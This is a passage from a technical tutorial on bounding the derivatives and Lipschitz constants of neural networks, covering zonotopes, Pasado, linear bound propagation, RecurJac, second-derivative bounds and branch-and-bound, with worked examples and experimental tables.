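| 4 layers | 31 times | 3.2 ms | 4.1 ms |
| 5 layers | 216 times | 4.0 ms | 5.9 ms |
| 4,106 neurons | 11,850 times | 120 ms | 580 ms |

Interval bounds loosen faster than zonotope bounds as networks get deeper, so the gain from zonotopes grows with depth. For the three smaller networks, the gain is largest when the maximum haze is around 0.03. Below 0.001, the two methods give bounds of similar size because there is little for either to overestimate. When the maximum haze is large, both methods give loose bounds and the ratio between them shrinks again.

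### Pasado: one enclosure for a whole derivative rule

The construction still encloses each nonlinear operation separately. Applying the chain rule to a sigmoid takes one sigmoid evaluation and two multiplications, each with its own error. In the x² example, treating a product as one operation halved the error. Pasado, a 2023 tool by Laurel and colleagues, applies the same idea to differentiation and adds only one new symbol for each use of the chain, product or quotient rule.

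The chain-rule term is f′(x)·y, where x is the input of an activation function f. In forward mode, y is the derivative that is propagated along with x. Suppose x lies in [a, b] and y in [c, d].

1. Compute f′(x)·y at evenly spaced points of the rectangle [a, b] × [c, d].
2. Fit a plane Ax + By + C to these values by linear regression. If A comes out as exactly 0, change it by less than 10⁻⁹.
3. Find D, the largest distance between f′(x)·y and the plane anywhere in the rectangle.
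4. Return the affine form Ax + By + C + Dε, where ε is new and x and y stand for their own affine forms.

Sampling doesn't compromise soundness because only step 3 has to be sound. A poor fit in step 2 gives a larger D and a looser bound, but the bound is still valid. Pasado also computes the exact minimum and maximum of f′(x)·y over the rectangle and keeps this interval alongside the affine form.

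Step 3 looks hard, since it asks for the maximum of a nonlinear function of two variables. To see why a few points suffice, write the deviation as

E(x, y) = f′(x)·y − Ax − By − C.

At a maximum or minimum inside the rectangle, both partial derivatives of E would have to be zero. The one with respect to x is f″(x)·y − A. Since A is not 0, this can vanish only where f″(x) is not 0 either. The second derivatives of E form the matrix

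| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **x** | f‴(x)·y | f″(x) |
| **y** | f″(x) | 0 |

with determinant −f″(x)². At any such point the determinant is negative, so the point is a saddle: E rises in some directions and falls in others. The extremes of E must therefore lie on the boundary of the rectangle.

On the left and right edges, x is fixed and E is linear in y, so its extremes are at the corners. On the lower and upper edges, y is fixed at c or d and E depends only on x. The candidates there are the corners, any points on the lower edge where f″(x)·c = A, and any points on the upper edge where f″(x)·d = A. Pasado must solve these equations reliably, which is possible for functions such as tanh, the sigmoid and the exponential. D is the largest value of |E| among the candidates.

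We can restrict the search to the boundary with a shorter argument that doesn't need A ≠ 0. For any fixed x, E is linear in y, so its extremes over y occur at c or d, and we only need to search the lower and upper edges.

For the product rule, x₁y₂ + x₂y₁, checking the 16 corners of a four-dimensional box is enough. The quotient rule requires checking the same 16 corners and the roots of up to eight cubic equations. Pasado uses these special rules only for the network's derivatives, and ordinary zonotope and interval rules for its values.

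### The sigmoid on a square

When f = σ, the expression to bound is σ(x)(1 − σ(x))·y. If x and y both range from −1 to 1, the slope σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) lies between 0.1966 (at x = ±1) and 0.25 (at x = 0), so the true range of the product is −0.25 to 0.25.

Step-by-step interval arithmetic gives a much looser bound. Both σ(x) and 1 − σ(x) lie in [0.269, 0.731], so their product is bounded by [0.072, 0.534], and multiplying by y gives about ±0.53.

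Now fit a plane. The slope is the same at x and −x, so by symmetry A = 0 and C = 0, and the enclosure has the form By ± D. (Pasado would shift A very slightly, which has no visible effect.) The deviation is largest at y = ±1, where it is the distance between B and the slope. The best B is halfway between 0.1966 and 0.25, which gives the band

0.2233·y ± 0.0267.

Regression minimises the average squared error rather than the largest error, so Pasado doesn't find exactly this band. On a fine grid it would find roughly 0.231·y ± 0.034. The table compares these enclosures and also includes ordinary zonotope operations.

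| Method | Enclosure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, step by step | interval only | ±0.53 |
| Intervals, exact range of the slope | interval only | ±0.25 |
| Zonotopes, step by step | 0.25·y ± 0.053 | ±0.30 |
| Regression on a fine grid | 0.231·y ± 0.034 | ±0.27 |
| Tightest band | 0.2233·y ± 0.0267 | ±0.25 |

The second row encloses the slope directly, without a zonotope, as in the interval section for tanh and the sigmoid. Its range is as tight as that of the tightest band, but it doesn't record how the result depends on y, information that later layers may need.

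Suppose that two neurons receive the same derivative y, their pre-activations x and x′ vary independently between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one result from the other. The exact intervals and the bands give each result the same range, but with the intervals, the difference ranges over ±0.5. With the bands, the two terms 0.2233·y cancel and only the errors remain, so the difference is within ±0.0534, a range about nine times narrower. This is also the true range, since the two slopes differ by at most 0.0534.

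Pasado's interval for each rule is the tightest possible for the given input ranges, so its derivative bounds are never looser than those of interval arithmetic. The paper does not prove that they are never looser than those of ordinary zonotopes. The implementation assumes exact arithmetic and lacks DeepJ's optional protection against rounding errors.

### Pasado's Lipschitz bounds

Laurel and colleagues repeated the haze experiment with Pasado on newly trained digit classifiers. For the fully connected networks, they used the same range of haze values as in 2022 and averaged over 1,000 images. For the convolutional networks, they varied the maximum haze from 0.063 to 0.63 and averaged over 30 images. The large fully connected network has the same architecture as the 4,106-neuron one above. The table gives average running times in seconds.

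| Network | Test accuracy | Intervals | Zonotopes | Pasado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 92.7% | 0.0034 | 0.0021 | 0.064 |
| Fully connected, 4 layers | 89.2% | 0.0038 | 0.0035 | 0.097 |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 86.7% | 0.0047 | 0.0053 | 0.135 |
| Fully connected, large | 95.8% | 0.054 | 0.36 | 1.49 |
| Convolutional, small | 98.5% | 3.38 | 3.64 | 4.70 |
| Convolutional, medium | 99.2% | 5.11 | 5.70 | 7.27 |
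| Convolutional, large | 98.9% | 115 | 212 | 191 |

On the smallest network, Pasado takes about 30 times as long as ordinary zonotopes because it spends most of that time fitting the planes. On the largest, it is slightly faster because each chain-rule step adds one symbol instead of several, and this saves more time in later layers than the fitting takes.

The headline result, which Laurel and colleagues put in the abstract, is that Pasado's Lipschitz bounds are up to 2,750 times tighter. The comparison is with their own zonotope method from the year before, and the figure comes from the large convolutional network. Gains elsewhere are much smaller:

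- On the five-layer network, Pasado's bounds are 4 to 100 times smaller than the zonotope bounds when the maximum haze is above 0.01.
- Below 0.001, the two methods give nearly the same bounds on the three smaller fully connected networks.
- The gain reaches 182 times on the large fully connected network, and roughly 50 times in the plots for the small and medium convolutional networks.

Multiplying the 2,750 by the 11,850 from the earlier paper doesn't give a total gain over intervals, because the two maxima come from different networks.

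As with DeepJ, Pasado's final bound can still be too large to be useful. On the large convolutional network, the zonotope bound exceeds Pasado's by as much as 1.99 × 10¹¹. The zonotope bound is never more than 2,750 times Pasado's, so Pasado's bound must be at least 7 × 10⁷ where the difference is largest.

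## Tighter bounds with linear relaxations and second derivatives

Linear bound propagation bounds a quantity above and below by linear functions of the inputs. A zonotope also does this, but its upper and lower bounds must have the same slope. Linear bound propagation lets the slopes differ, so each bound can fit more closely. This helps with the derivative of a ReLU, which is a step function.

The method replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear relaxation, a pair of linear functions that bound the operation from below and above over the range of its inputs. It starts from the quantity we want to bound and substitutes backward, one operation at a time, until only the network's inputs remain. For an upper bound, it replaces terms that have positive coefficients with their upper linear functions and terms that have negative coefficients with their lower ones.

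Take the tanh network f = 2·tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂) again, with x₁ from 0.1 to 0.3 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.4. Its derivative with respect to x₁ is 2s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of tanh at z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. An upper bound on the derivative needs an upper line for s₁ and a lower line for s₂:

- s₁ ≤ 1.075 − 0.533z₁, the tangent to the slope curve at z₁ = 0.3
- s₂ ≥ 0.971 + 0.187z₂, the chord between the ends of the range of z₂.

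Substituting both lines, and then the formulas for z₁ and z₂, gives

∂f/∂x₁ ≤ 1.179 − 1.254x₁ − 0.879x₂.

The right side is largest at the corner (0.1, 0.2), where it equals 0.878. The same procedure gives a lower bound of 0.279. Interval arithmetic gave 0.269 to 0.915, and the true range is 0.279 to 0.840. The interval bound is looser because it combines the value of s₁ at (0.1, 0.2) with the value of s₂ at (0.1, 0.4), whereas the linear function is maximized at a single point.

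The tightness of the bound depends on the choice of lines. With the tangent at the middle of the range, z₁ = 0.5, the upper bound would be 0.911, hardly better than the interval result. Verifiers can treat such choices as parameters and search for the values that give the tightest final bound.

### The extended graph

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier α,β-CROWN applies this method to derivatives. The verifier represents a function as a computation graph, in which each node is an elementary operation and each edge passes a result to the next operation. To bound a derivative, it works backward from the output and attaches a gradient node to each operation, which computes the local derivative for the chain rule. This makes reverse-mode AD part of the graph, so the verifier can relax it in the same way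 as the network itself.

A check of |∂f/∂xᵢ| ≤ K then goes as follows.

1. Build the graph of f and extend it with the gradient nodes. Call the resulting derivative d.
2. Add the outputs K − d and K + d. The verifier proves that an expression is positive over a box, so a two-sided limit becomes two conditions.
3. Bound the input of every nonlinear operation, because its relaxation depends on that range. The tightest option is to run the same backward substitution on the part of the graph that ends at that input.
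4. Relax each nonlinear operation and substitute back from the two outputs to the network's inputs.
5. Minimise the resulting linear functions over the box. Each input goes to the lower end of its interval if its coefficient is positive and to the upper end if it is negative.

According to Li and colleagues, a backward substitution takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation. The verifier can also process many boxes in parallel on a graphics processor.

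The tutorial lists support for the four arithmetic operations, squares, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions, ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, GELU, matrix products and convolutions, among others. These are enough for the derivative of a tanh network, because the slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², which needs only a square and a subtraction once tanh is computed. The list is not complete, but it doesn't include the step function, which is the slope of ReLU, so an engineer with a ReLU network should check how the tool handles this slope before relying on its derivative bounds.

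Deeper networks also multiply slopes by derivatives from other layers. For a product uv with u in [a, b] and v in [c, d], the verifier uses the McCormick bounds:

- uv ≤ cu + bv − bc and uv ≤ du + av − ad
- uv ≥ cu + av − ac and uv ≥ du + bv − bd.

Any weighted average of the two upper bounds is also an upper bound, and the same holds for the lower bounds. In the sigmoid example from the last section, a slope s between 0.1966 and 0.25 multiplied a derivative y between −1 and 1. The two upper bounds are −s + 0.25y + 0.25 and s + 0.1966y − 0.1966. Averaging them cancels s and gives 0.2233y + 0.0267. The lower bounds average to 0.2233y − 0.0267. These two lines form the tightest band around sy, which Pasado's regression only approximated.

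### The running example with sloped lines

In the running example, the derivative is 2·H(z₁) + 2·H(z₂), where H is the step function from 0 to 1. The input z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.6 lies between −1.6 and 0.4, and z₂ = −x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 lies between −1.1 and 0.9. Interval arithmetic bounds each step above by the constant 1, so its upper bound on the derivative is 4.

A sloped line 1 + αz is also a valid upper bound if, over the neuron's input range, it is at least 1 for z ≥ 0 and at least 0 for z < 0. The first condition includes z = 0 because the Clarke Jacobian allows every slope up to 1 there. Both conditions hold if α is not negative and the line is at least 0 at the lower end of the range. So α₁ can be as large as 1/1.6 = 0.625 for the first neuron, and α₂ can be as large as 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909 for the second.

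With s = x₁ + x₂, which ranges from −1 to 1, the two lines add up to

∂f/∂x₁ ≤ 4 − 1.2α₁ − 0.2α₂ + 2(α₁ − α₂)s.

The largest value over the region is 4 − 1.2α₁ − 0.2α₂ + 2|α₁ − α₂|.

| Upper lines | α₁ | α₂ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (intervals) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steepest allowed | 0.625 | 0.909 | 3.64 |
| Equal slopes | 0.625 | 0.625 | 3.125 |

The steepest lines fit each step best individually, but they leave a term that grows as s moves away from zero. If the slopes are equal, that term cancels because z₁ + z₂ is always −0.7.

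No other pair of lines gives a tighter bound. At s = −0.1, the second neuron is just switching, so its line must be at least 1, and the first neuron has z₁ = −0.7. Any line that is at least 0 at −1.6 and at least 1 at 0 must be at least 0.5625 at −0.7, so the total can't fall below 2 + 1.125 = 3.125. The bound therefore proves every limit from 3.125 upward but not K = 3, although the true maximum is 2.

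### Fast-Lip and RecurJac

Fast-Lip and RecurJac (both 2018) bound the Jacobian without an explicit graph. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, they do the same calculation. For each neuron, they multiply the weight from the input by the weight to the output. To get the upper bound, they multiply each positive product by the neuron's largest slope and each negative product by its smallest, then add the results. On the running example, this gives 4 again.

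The methods differ when a network has more layers. Consider one input x, two neurons in the first hidden layer and one neuron in the second. Both first-layer neurons receive x with weight 1 and have slopes δ₁ and δ₂ between 0.5 and 1. The last neuron receives their outputs with weights 2 and −2, has a slope d between 0 and 1, and passes its result to the output with weight 1. The derivative is

∂f/∂x = 2dδ₁ − 2dδ₂.

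If a verifier keeps only an interval for each intermediate derivative, it bounds 2d by [0, 2] and −2d by [−2, 0]. Multiplying these intervals by the first-layer slopes and adding the results gives [−2, 2].

RecurJac uses the signs of these intervals. Since 2d is never negative, its term is largest when δ₁ = 1, and since −2d is never positive, its term is largest when δ₂ = 0.5. RecurJac fixes the slopes at these values and merges the two weight matrices into one, which gives 2d − d = d. The upper bound is now 1, and by symmetry the lower bound is −1. The remaining network has one layer fewer, so the procedure can repeat. For an intermediate derivative that may have either sign, RecurJac uses its interval instead.

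The recursion requires a continuous activation function that is differentiable almost everywhere and has a slope between 0 and a fixed maximum. ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU, sigmoid, tanh and arctan qualify. GELU does not, because it slopes downward for some negative inputs. Zhang and colleagues ran RecurJac on a five-layer tanh network.

For image classifiers, RecurJac's bounds on local Lipschitz constants in small regions were up to about a hundred times smaller than Fast-Lip's. The largest network tested had ten layers and up to 2,048 neurons per layer. On one processor core, Fast-Lip took 2.4 seconds per bound for this network and RecurJac took 10.5 seconds. A version of RecurJac that starts from the input sometimes gave slightly tighter bounds but took at least an hour, because it repeats the recursion for every pixel.

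In another test, they searched for the largest region around an image in which they could prove that at least one partial derivative of the class score is nonzero. They used networks with 2 to 10 layers of 20 neurons and averaged over 500 images. For the two-layer network, this region covered the entire domain. For deeper networks, it shrank steadily as layers were added, as in the DeepJ experiments.

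Zhang and colleagues also use slope limits to bound the output change more tightly. They compute a limit for each of several nested regions and apply it only to the part of the path outside the smaller regions. When the slope is smaller near the centre, this gives a tighter bound than multiplying the whole distance by a single limit for the largest region. For the tanh network above, the interval bounds on boxes of side 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 around (0.2, 0.3) give limits of 0.666, 0.750 and 0.915. If x₁ moves by 0.1 from the centre, the last limit alone allows the output to change by 0.092. Using all three reduces this to 0.025 × 0.666 + 0.025 × 0.750 + 0.05 × 0.915 = 0.081.

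### A relaxation for the Clarke Jacobian

RecurJac's interval fallback loses information whenever an intermediate derivative may be positive or negative. Shi and colleagues replace it with a linear relaxation. Let J be the derivative of the output with respect to the output of an unstable ReLU, with J between L < 0 and U > 0. To continue backward, the verifier multiplies J by the ReLU's slope Δ, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The product lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). Straight lines through the endpoints of these two curves give

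−|L|·(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ J·Δ ≤ U·(J − L)/(U − L).

RecurJac would use the constants L and U. For L = −1.5 and U = 1.5, the lines are 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75, so they are 1.5 apart, while the constants are 3 apart. For other values of L and U, the distance between the lines varies with J, but its average over the range is still half the distance between the constants.

The gain is larger when several terms depend on the same J. Suppose two unstable neurons receive the derivatives J and −J, and the next step adds the results. The constant bounds give a total of 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, while the linear bounds give (0.5J + 0.75) + (−0.5J + 0.75) = 1.5. The linear result is exact if both slopes can take any value from 0 to 1, because the largest possible total is then |J|, which reaches 1.5.

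Shi and colleagues prove that no other linear bounds in J are as tight for a single neuron. But their relaxation allows Δ to be any number between 0 and 1, regardless of the pre-activation z. In a network with one hidden layer, J is a fixed weight, so the relaxation gives the same bound as intervals, which is 4 on the running example. The lines 1 + αz, which gave 3.125, account for the dependence on z.

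For activations other than ReLU, the method finds the range of the slope and then fits lines to the product in the same way. To bound the Lipschitz constant, it adds a final node that sums the absolute partial derivatives and relaxes each absolute value with a line.

If time allows, the method also branches on unstable neurons. It splits a neuron's pre-activation range at zero, so the slope is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, and takes the larger of the two resulting bounds. To choose a neuron, it estimates how much each split would tighten the bound, using the gap between the two lines and the weight of that gap in the final bound. Branching may create cases that no input can produce, such as the case in the running example where both neurons are active. If the verifier doesn't detect that this case is empty, the bound remains 4.

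The first experiments used small networks with 16 inputs, each allowed to vary by ±0.1. The table gives bounds on the local Lipschitz constant, where the distance between two input points is the largest change in any single input. "Weight norms" is the product of the norms of the weight matrices. The branching ran for up to a minute.

| Network | Weight norms | RecurJac | Linear relaxation | With branching | Exact |
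|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 2, width 32 | 29.3 | 15.45 | 16.00 | 15.42 | 15.42 |
| Depth 4, width 32 | 37.0 | 13.95 | 13.24 | 12.36 | 12.32 |
| Depth 8, width 32 | 181 | 195 | 35.6 | 30.3 | not found in 1,000 s |
| Depth 3, width 64 | 33.0 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 16.3 | not found in 1,000 s |
| Depth 3, width 128 | 49.4 | 47.2 | 35.7 | 28.7 | not found in 1,000 s |

On the shallowest network, RecurJac's bound is tighter than the one from linear relaxation without branching. This is consistent with the optimality proof, which covers only the lines for a single neuron, not the final bound. On the eight-layer network, RecurJac's bound is looser than the product of weight norms, which doesn't depend on the input region.

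A larger region can have the same effect on the newer method. When each input of the width-64 network may vary by ±0.2, the linear relaxation gives 40.3, and branching lowers this to 32.7. The product of weight norms is still 33.0. LipSDP, which computes a global constant by semidefinite programming (a form of optimisation over matrices), gives 27.3. Computing several bounds and keeping the smallest is therefore worthwhile.

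The next table shows averages over 100 images for image classifiers, without branching.

| Network | Weight norms | RecurJac | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 3 layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 |
| CIFAR10, convolutional, 4 layers | 1.71 million | 79,275 | 18,638 |
| CIFAR10, convolutional, 6 layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million |
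| TinyImageNet, convolutional, 4 layers | 1.51 million | 24,032 | 4,557 |
| TinyImageNet, convolutional, 6 layers | 87.1 million | 714,189 | 25,096 |

The linear relaxation took between 5 and 137 seconds per image. Branching for up to a minute reduced the bound on the fully connected network from 688 to 397, but the bound on the MNIST convolutional network only from 5,473 to 5,459. These numbers bound the sum of the absolute derivatives over all pixel values. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a bound of 18,638 allows an average absolute derivative of about 6. The bounds for the two six-layer networks are still too large for most purposes, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that networks with tens of convolutional layers remain difficult.

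They also used the derivative bounds to check monotonicity in an income classifier. For each of 100 people, they let one feature vary over its full range in the dataset and held the rest fixed. The table gives the share of people for whom each method proved that the score for high income rises with the feature.

| Feature | RecurJac | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Education level | 55% | 58% |
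| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved that a score always falls. The remaining cases are undecided. The methods differ modestly here, but Shi and colleagues expect the differences to grow with larger networks and datasets.

### Bounds from second derivatives

For a smooth network, we can compute the derivative exactly at the centre of the region and then bound how far it can change. Let c be the centre of a box, and suppose that |∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ everywhere in the box. Along the straight line from c to another point x, the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ changes at a rate of Σⱼ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ · (xⱼ − cⱼ). Adding up this rate gives

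|∂f/∂xᵢ(x) − ∂f/∂xᵢ(c)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|xⱼ − cⱼ|.

The second derivatives form the Hessian matrix. For deep networks, a verifier may have only a single bound M on the Hessian's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. In that case, the right side becomes M times the straight-line distance from c to x. In a box with n inputs that each vary by ±r, this distance is at most r√n, so the limit K holds if

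|∂f/∂xᵢ(c)| + M·r·√n ≤ K.

For 784 pixels, √n is 28, so the single bound M is much less useful for images than for a handful of inputs.

The tanh network's derivative at the centre (0.2, 0.3) is 0.583. The table compares the bound computed from separate limits Mᵢⱼ with the interval bound.

| Side of the box | Second-derivative bound | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | [0.202, 0.964] | [0.269, 0.915] | 0.279 to 0.840 |
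| 0.1 | [0.411, 0.755] | [0.423, 0.750] | 0.433 to 0.721 |
| 0.05 | [0.503, 0.663] | [0.501, 0.666] | 0.509 to 0.654 |

On the largest box, the second-derivative bound is looser than the interval bound. But each time the box's side halves, the second-derivative bound's excess at the upper end falls to about a quarter, from 0.124 to 0.033 to 0.009. The interval bound's excess falls more slowly, from 0.075 to 0.029 to 0.012.

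The signs of the second derivatives can even give the exact range of a partial derivative. On the largest box, interval arithmetic bounds ∂²f/∂x₁² between −2.07 and −0.87 and ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ between −1.74 and −0.53. Both are negative, so ∂f/∂x₁ falls whenever either input rises. Its maximum is therefore at the corner (0.1, 0.2) and its minimum at (0.3, 0.4). Evaluating it at these two corners gives the range 0.279 to 0.840.

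The main difficulty is bounding the Hessian of a deep network. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, use the inequality

‖∇²f‖₂ ≤ Σₗ ‖∂zₗ/∂x‖₂² · maxⱼ |σ″(zₗⱼ)|·|∂f/∂hₗⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the hidden layers and j over the neurons in a layer. Each term combines how fast the layer's pre-activations respond to the inputs, how sharply the activation function bends, and how fast the output responds to the neuron. For tanh, the curvature |σ″| is at most 0.77, and a known pre-activation range often gives a smaller value.

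To bound how strongly the network responds to its inputs, Sharifi and Fazlyab write each activation as a linear part plus a remainder, σ(z) = dz + ψ(z). The slope of tanh is between 0 and 1, so with d = 0.5 the remainder has a slope between −0.5 and 0.5. The linear parts combine with the weight matrices into a single matrix, whose norm can be smaller than the product of the separate norms. They prove that setting d to half of each neuron's largest slope never makes the bound worse than the product of norms. The gain can be small. In a two-neuron example, this choice lowers the bound from 6.22 to 6.09, and the best choice of d lowers it to 5.96.

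The method was developed to bound a network's outputs. The output's value and gradient at the centre of the input region give a linear approximation, and the Hessian bound limits its error. The experiments compared it with ReachLipBnB, an earlier method that uses only a Lipschitz constant. Both methods split the input region until the bound reaches a set accuracy. The test networks were tanh controllers for a simple two-dimensional system and a six-dimensional model of a quadrotor.

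| System | Method | Subregions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | Lipschitz constant only | 1,900 | 0.95 s |
| Two-dimensional | Gradient and Hessian bound | 600 | 0.40 s |
| Quadrotor | Lipschitz constant only | 4.89 million | 679 s |
| Quadrotor | Gradient and Hessian bound | 0.93 million | 386 s |

The method's running time grows quickly with depth. On small random tanh networks, it took 0.05 seconds with one hidden layer, 1.9 seconds with two and 47.5 seconds with three. These results show that the Hessian bounds are tight enough to save work when bounding outputs. The experiments did not test derivative limits, so they provide only indirect evidence about them.

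The second-derivative method requires activations whose second derivative exists and is continuous, such as tanh, sigmoid and SoftPlus. It would be unsound with ReLU. At the centre (0, 0) of the running example, neither neuron is active and the gradient is 0. The second derivatives are also 0 wherever they exist, so the formula would give a derivative of 0 throughout the region, but the derivative jumps to 2 when x₁ + x₂ passes 0.6.

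### Limits from a Lipschitz certifier

Some tools compute a Lipschitz constant without bounding the partial derivatives one by one. If L bounds the length of the gradient, ‖∇f‖₂, over a region, then |∂f/∂xᵢ| ≤ L for every input i, because no entry of a vector can exceed the vector's length. So if L ≤ K, every partial derivative stays between −K and K over the region. However, L alone gives no tighter limit for a particular input.

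*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) presents a recent certifier of this kind. LipSDP solves one semidefinite program for the whole network, which takes a very large amount of computation when the network is deep. The new certifier splits that program into a sequence of small problems, one per layer, so the computation grows in proportion to the depth. It has three variants that trade accuracy for speed. One adjusts a separate parameter for each neuron, another adjusts a single parameter per layer, and the fastest uses a closed formula.

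The certifier also uses the input region, which LipSDP ignores. At each layer, it does the following:

1. It bounds how fast each neuron's pre-activation can change with the input.
2. It multiplies this rate by the radius of the region and adds the result to, and subtracts it from, the pre-activation at the centre. This gives a range for the pre-activation.
3. It finds the smallest and largest slope of the activation in that range and uses them when it moves to the next layer.

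Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrowing the slope ranges never loosens the optimal bound of the full semidefinite program. In their experiments, the local bounds approached the exact gradient norm as the region shrank to a point.

The paper's explicit formula for tanh takes the largest slope at the endpoint nearer to zero, which is wrong if zero lies between the endpoints. For a pre-activation between −0.3 and 0.1, the formula gives a largest slope of 0.990, but the slope reaches 1 at zero. A bound based on the smaller value could be unsound, so anyone who reimplements the method should derive the slope ranges from its general definition.

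The certifier covers a ball, so certifying a whole box requires a ball that contains it. If each of n inputs varies by ±r, the smallest such ball has radius r√n, which is about 2.2r for five inputs and 28r for 784. This ball also includes many points outside the box.

Xu and Sivaranjani extend the certificate to any subset of inputs and outputs by keeping only the matching columns of the first weight matrix and rows of the last. Selecting only input i bounds |∂f/∂xᵢ|, and the slope ranges still cover the whole region. Each input that needs its own bound requires a separate calculation.

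On the running example, the true gradient is (2, 2) wherever a neuron is active, so its length is at most 2√2 ≈ 2.83. A certifier that found this value would prove K = 3 for both inputs. But a certificate that uses only the slope ranges must hold for every activation function with slopes in those ranges. Both ranges here are [0, 1], so the certificate must cover the case where both neurons have slope 1 everywhere. The gradient would then be (4, 4), with length 4√2 ≈ 5.66, so the certifier can't return a smaller bound. With only x₁ selected, its bound can't be below 4, which is what intervals gave.

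## Deciding the cases that a bound leaves open

If the computed range of a derivative extends past the limit K, either the property is false or the bound is too loose. An engineer can then search for an input where the derivative passes the limit, split the region and bound each part separately, or run an exact method. The search should come first, because it needs only ordinary derivative evaluations and a single violation proves the property false.

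### Searching for a violating input

In a smooth network, the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ has its own gradient, made up of second derivatives, which AD computes by differentiating the derivative program again. A search can start at a point in the region, take a step along this gradient, and move any coordinate that has left its interval back to the nearest end. It repeats this until the derivative exceeds K or stops rising. To test the lower limit −K, it steps against the gradient instead.

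For the tanh network f = 2·tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ from 0.1 to 0.3 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.4, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.915 on the derivative with respect to x₁. This bound doesn't show whether the derivative stays within a limit of 0.8. At the centre of the box, (0.2, 0.3), the derivative is 0.583 and its gradient is (−1.65, −1.26). A step of 0.1 times this gradient leads to (0.035, 0.174), which is outside the box, and the nearest point in the box is (0.1, 0.2). The derivative there is 0.840, which exceeds the limit.

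This method fails on a ReLU network because the derivative is piecewise constant. In the running example, both neurons are inactive at (0.2, 0.2). The derivative is 0 there and at every nearby point, so its gradient is also 0 and gives the search no direction. The search has to move between activation patterns instead, which are the combinations of active and inactive neurons.

A search for violations can temporarily replace the step function H(z) with a steep sigmoid, such as σ(10z). The smoothed derivative at (0.2, 0.2) then rises by about 1.97 per unit of either input. Moving by 0.1 times this gradient leads to (0.397, 0.397), where the first neuron is active and the true derivative is 2, which would violate a limit of 1.

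A search can also choose the next pattern directly. For a fixed pattern, every pre-activation is a linear function of the inputs, so the inputs that produce the pattern satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A linear program, which optimises a linear function under such inequalities, can quickly find one of these inputs or show that none exists. If the search starts from the pattern with both neurons inactive, switching on the first neuron raises the derivative to 2, and the linear program can return (0.5, 0.5) as an input that produces the new pattern. Switching on the second neuron as well would raise the derivative to 4, but no input produces that pattern.

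Random points are a weak substitute for a directed search. The largest gradient norm that Jordan and Dimakis found at random points was 42% below the exact maximum for small networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and 33% below it for networks with ten inputs trained on synthetic data. In *ExLipBaB*, Splittgerber (2026) used a grid of five million points, or about four values per input, on two networks that predict wine quality from 11 inputs. The largest value on the grid was 96% of the true maximum for the smaller network but only 39% for the larger one.

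### Confirming a violation

A search works in floating-point arithmetic, so its result needs a check before anyone reports a violation.

1. Make sure that every coordinate lies in its interval.
2. Look for ReLU pre-activations that are zero, or so close to zero that rounding could change their sign. If there are any, move the point slightly and evaluate the derivative again.
3. Bound the derivative at this single point with interval arithmetic and outward rounding. If the whole interval lies above K or below −K, the violation is real.

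For example, the derivative of the tanh network at (0.1, 0.2) exceeds a limit of 0.84 by only 0.0002. Rounding errors in a network this small are around 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision, so an interval that allows for them still lies above the limit. A ReLU network can instead be evaluated exactly with fractions, because every floating-point weight is a fraction and computing the network and its derivative takes only additions, multiplications and comparisons.

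Kinks require a separate step because automatic differentiation (AD) can return a wrong derivative there. Jordan and Dimakis prove that AD always returns a member of the Clarke Jacobian if the network is in general position. Roughly, the kinks of different neurons may cross but not coincide. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) violates this condition because both of its kinks are at zero. Almost every choice of weights satisfies it, but a hand-built network or one with duplicated neurons may not.

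In a network in general position, a value above K at a kink is a real violation, and the derivative also exceeds K at some nearby points without a kink. The Clarke Jacobian contains only limits of nearby derivatives and averages of those limits, and an average can't exceed the largest number averaged.

### Branch and bound

If the search finds nothing, the verifier can split the region and bound the derivative on each part. Branch and bound repeats this only on the parts where the bound still crosses the limit.

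1. Put the whole region on a list, together with a sound range for the derivative.
2. Remove every part whose range lies between −K and K. If the list is empty, the property is proved.
3. Take the part whose range extends furthest past the limit and evaluate the derivative at one or more points in it. If this gives a confirmed violation, stop.
4. Split that part, bound the derivative on each piece, add the pieces to the list, and return to step 2.

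If time runs out, the verdict is "unknown", but the largest bound still on the list is a valid limit on the derivative over the whole region. Points on the border between two parts need no separate check, even if the border is a kink, because the derivatives on both sides lie between −K and K, and so does every value between them.

For the tanh network on the same box, the true maximum is 0.840, so a limit of 0.85 holds, but the interval bound of 0.915 is too high to prove it. Halving both sides gives four boxes, three of which have bounds of at most 0.80. The fourth, at the corner (0.1, 0.2), has a bound of 0.869. Splitting it into four leaves only one box above the limit, with a bound of 0.852, and splitting that box into four brings every bound below 0.85. The proof uses ten boxes, whereas dividing the whole region into boxes of the smallest size would take 64.

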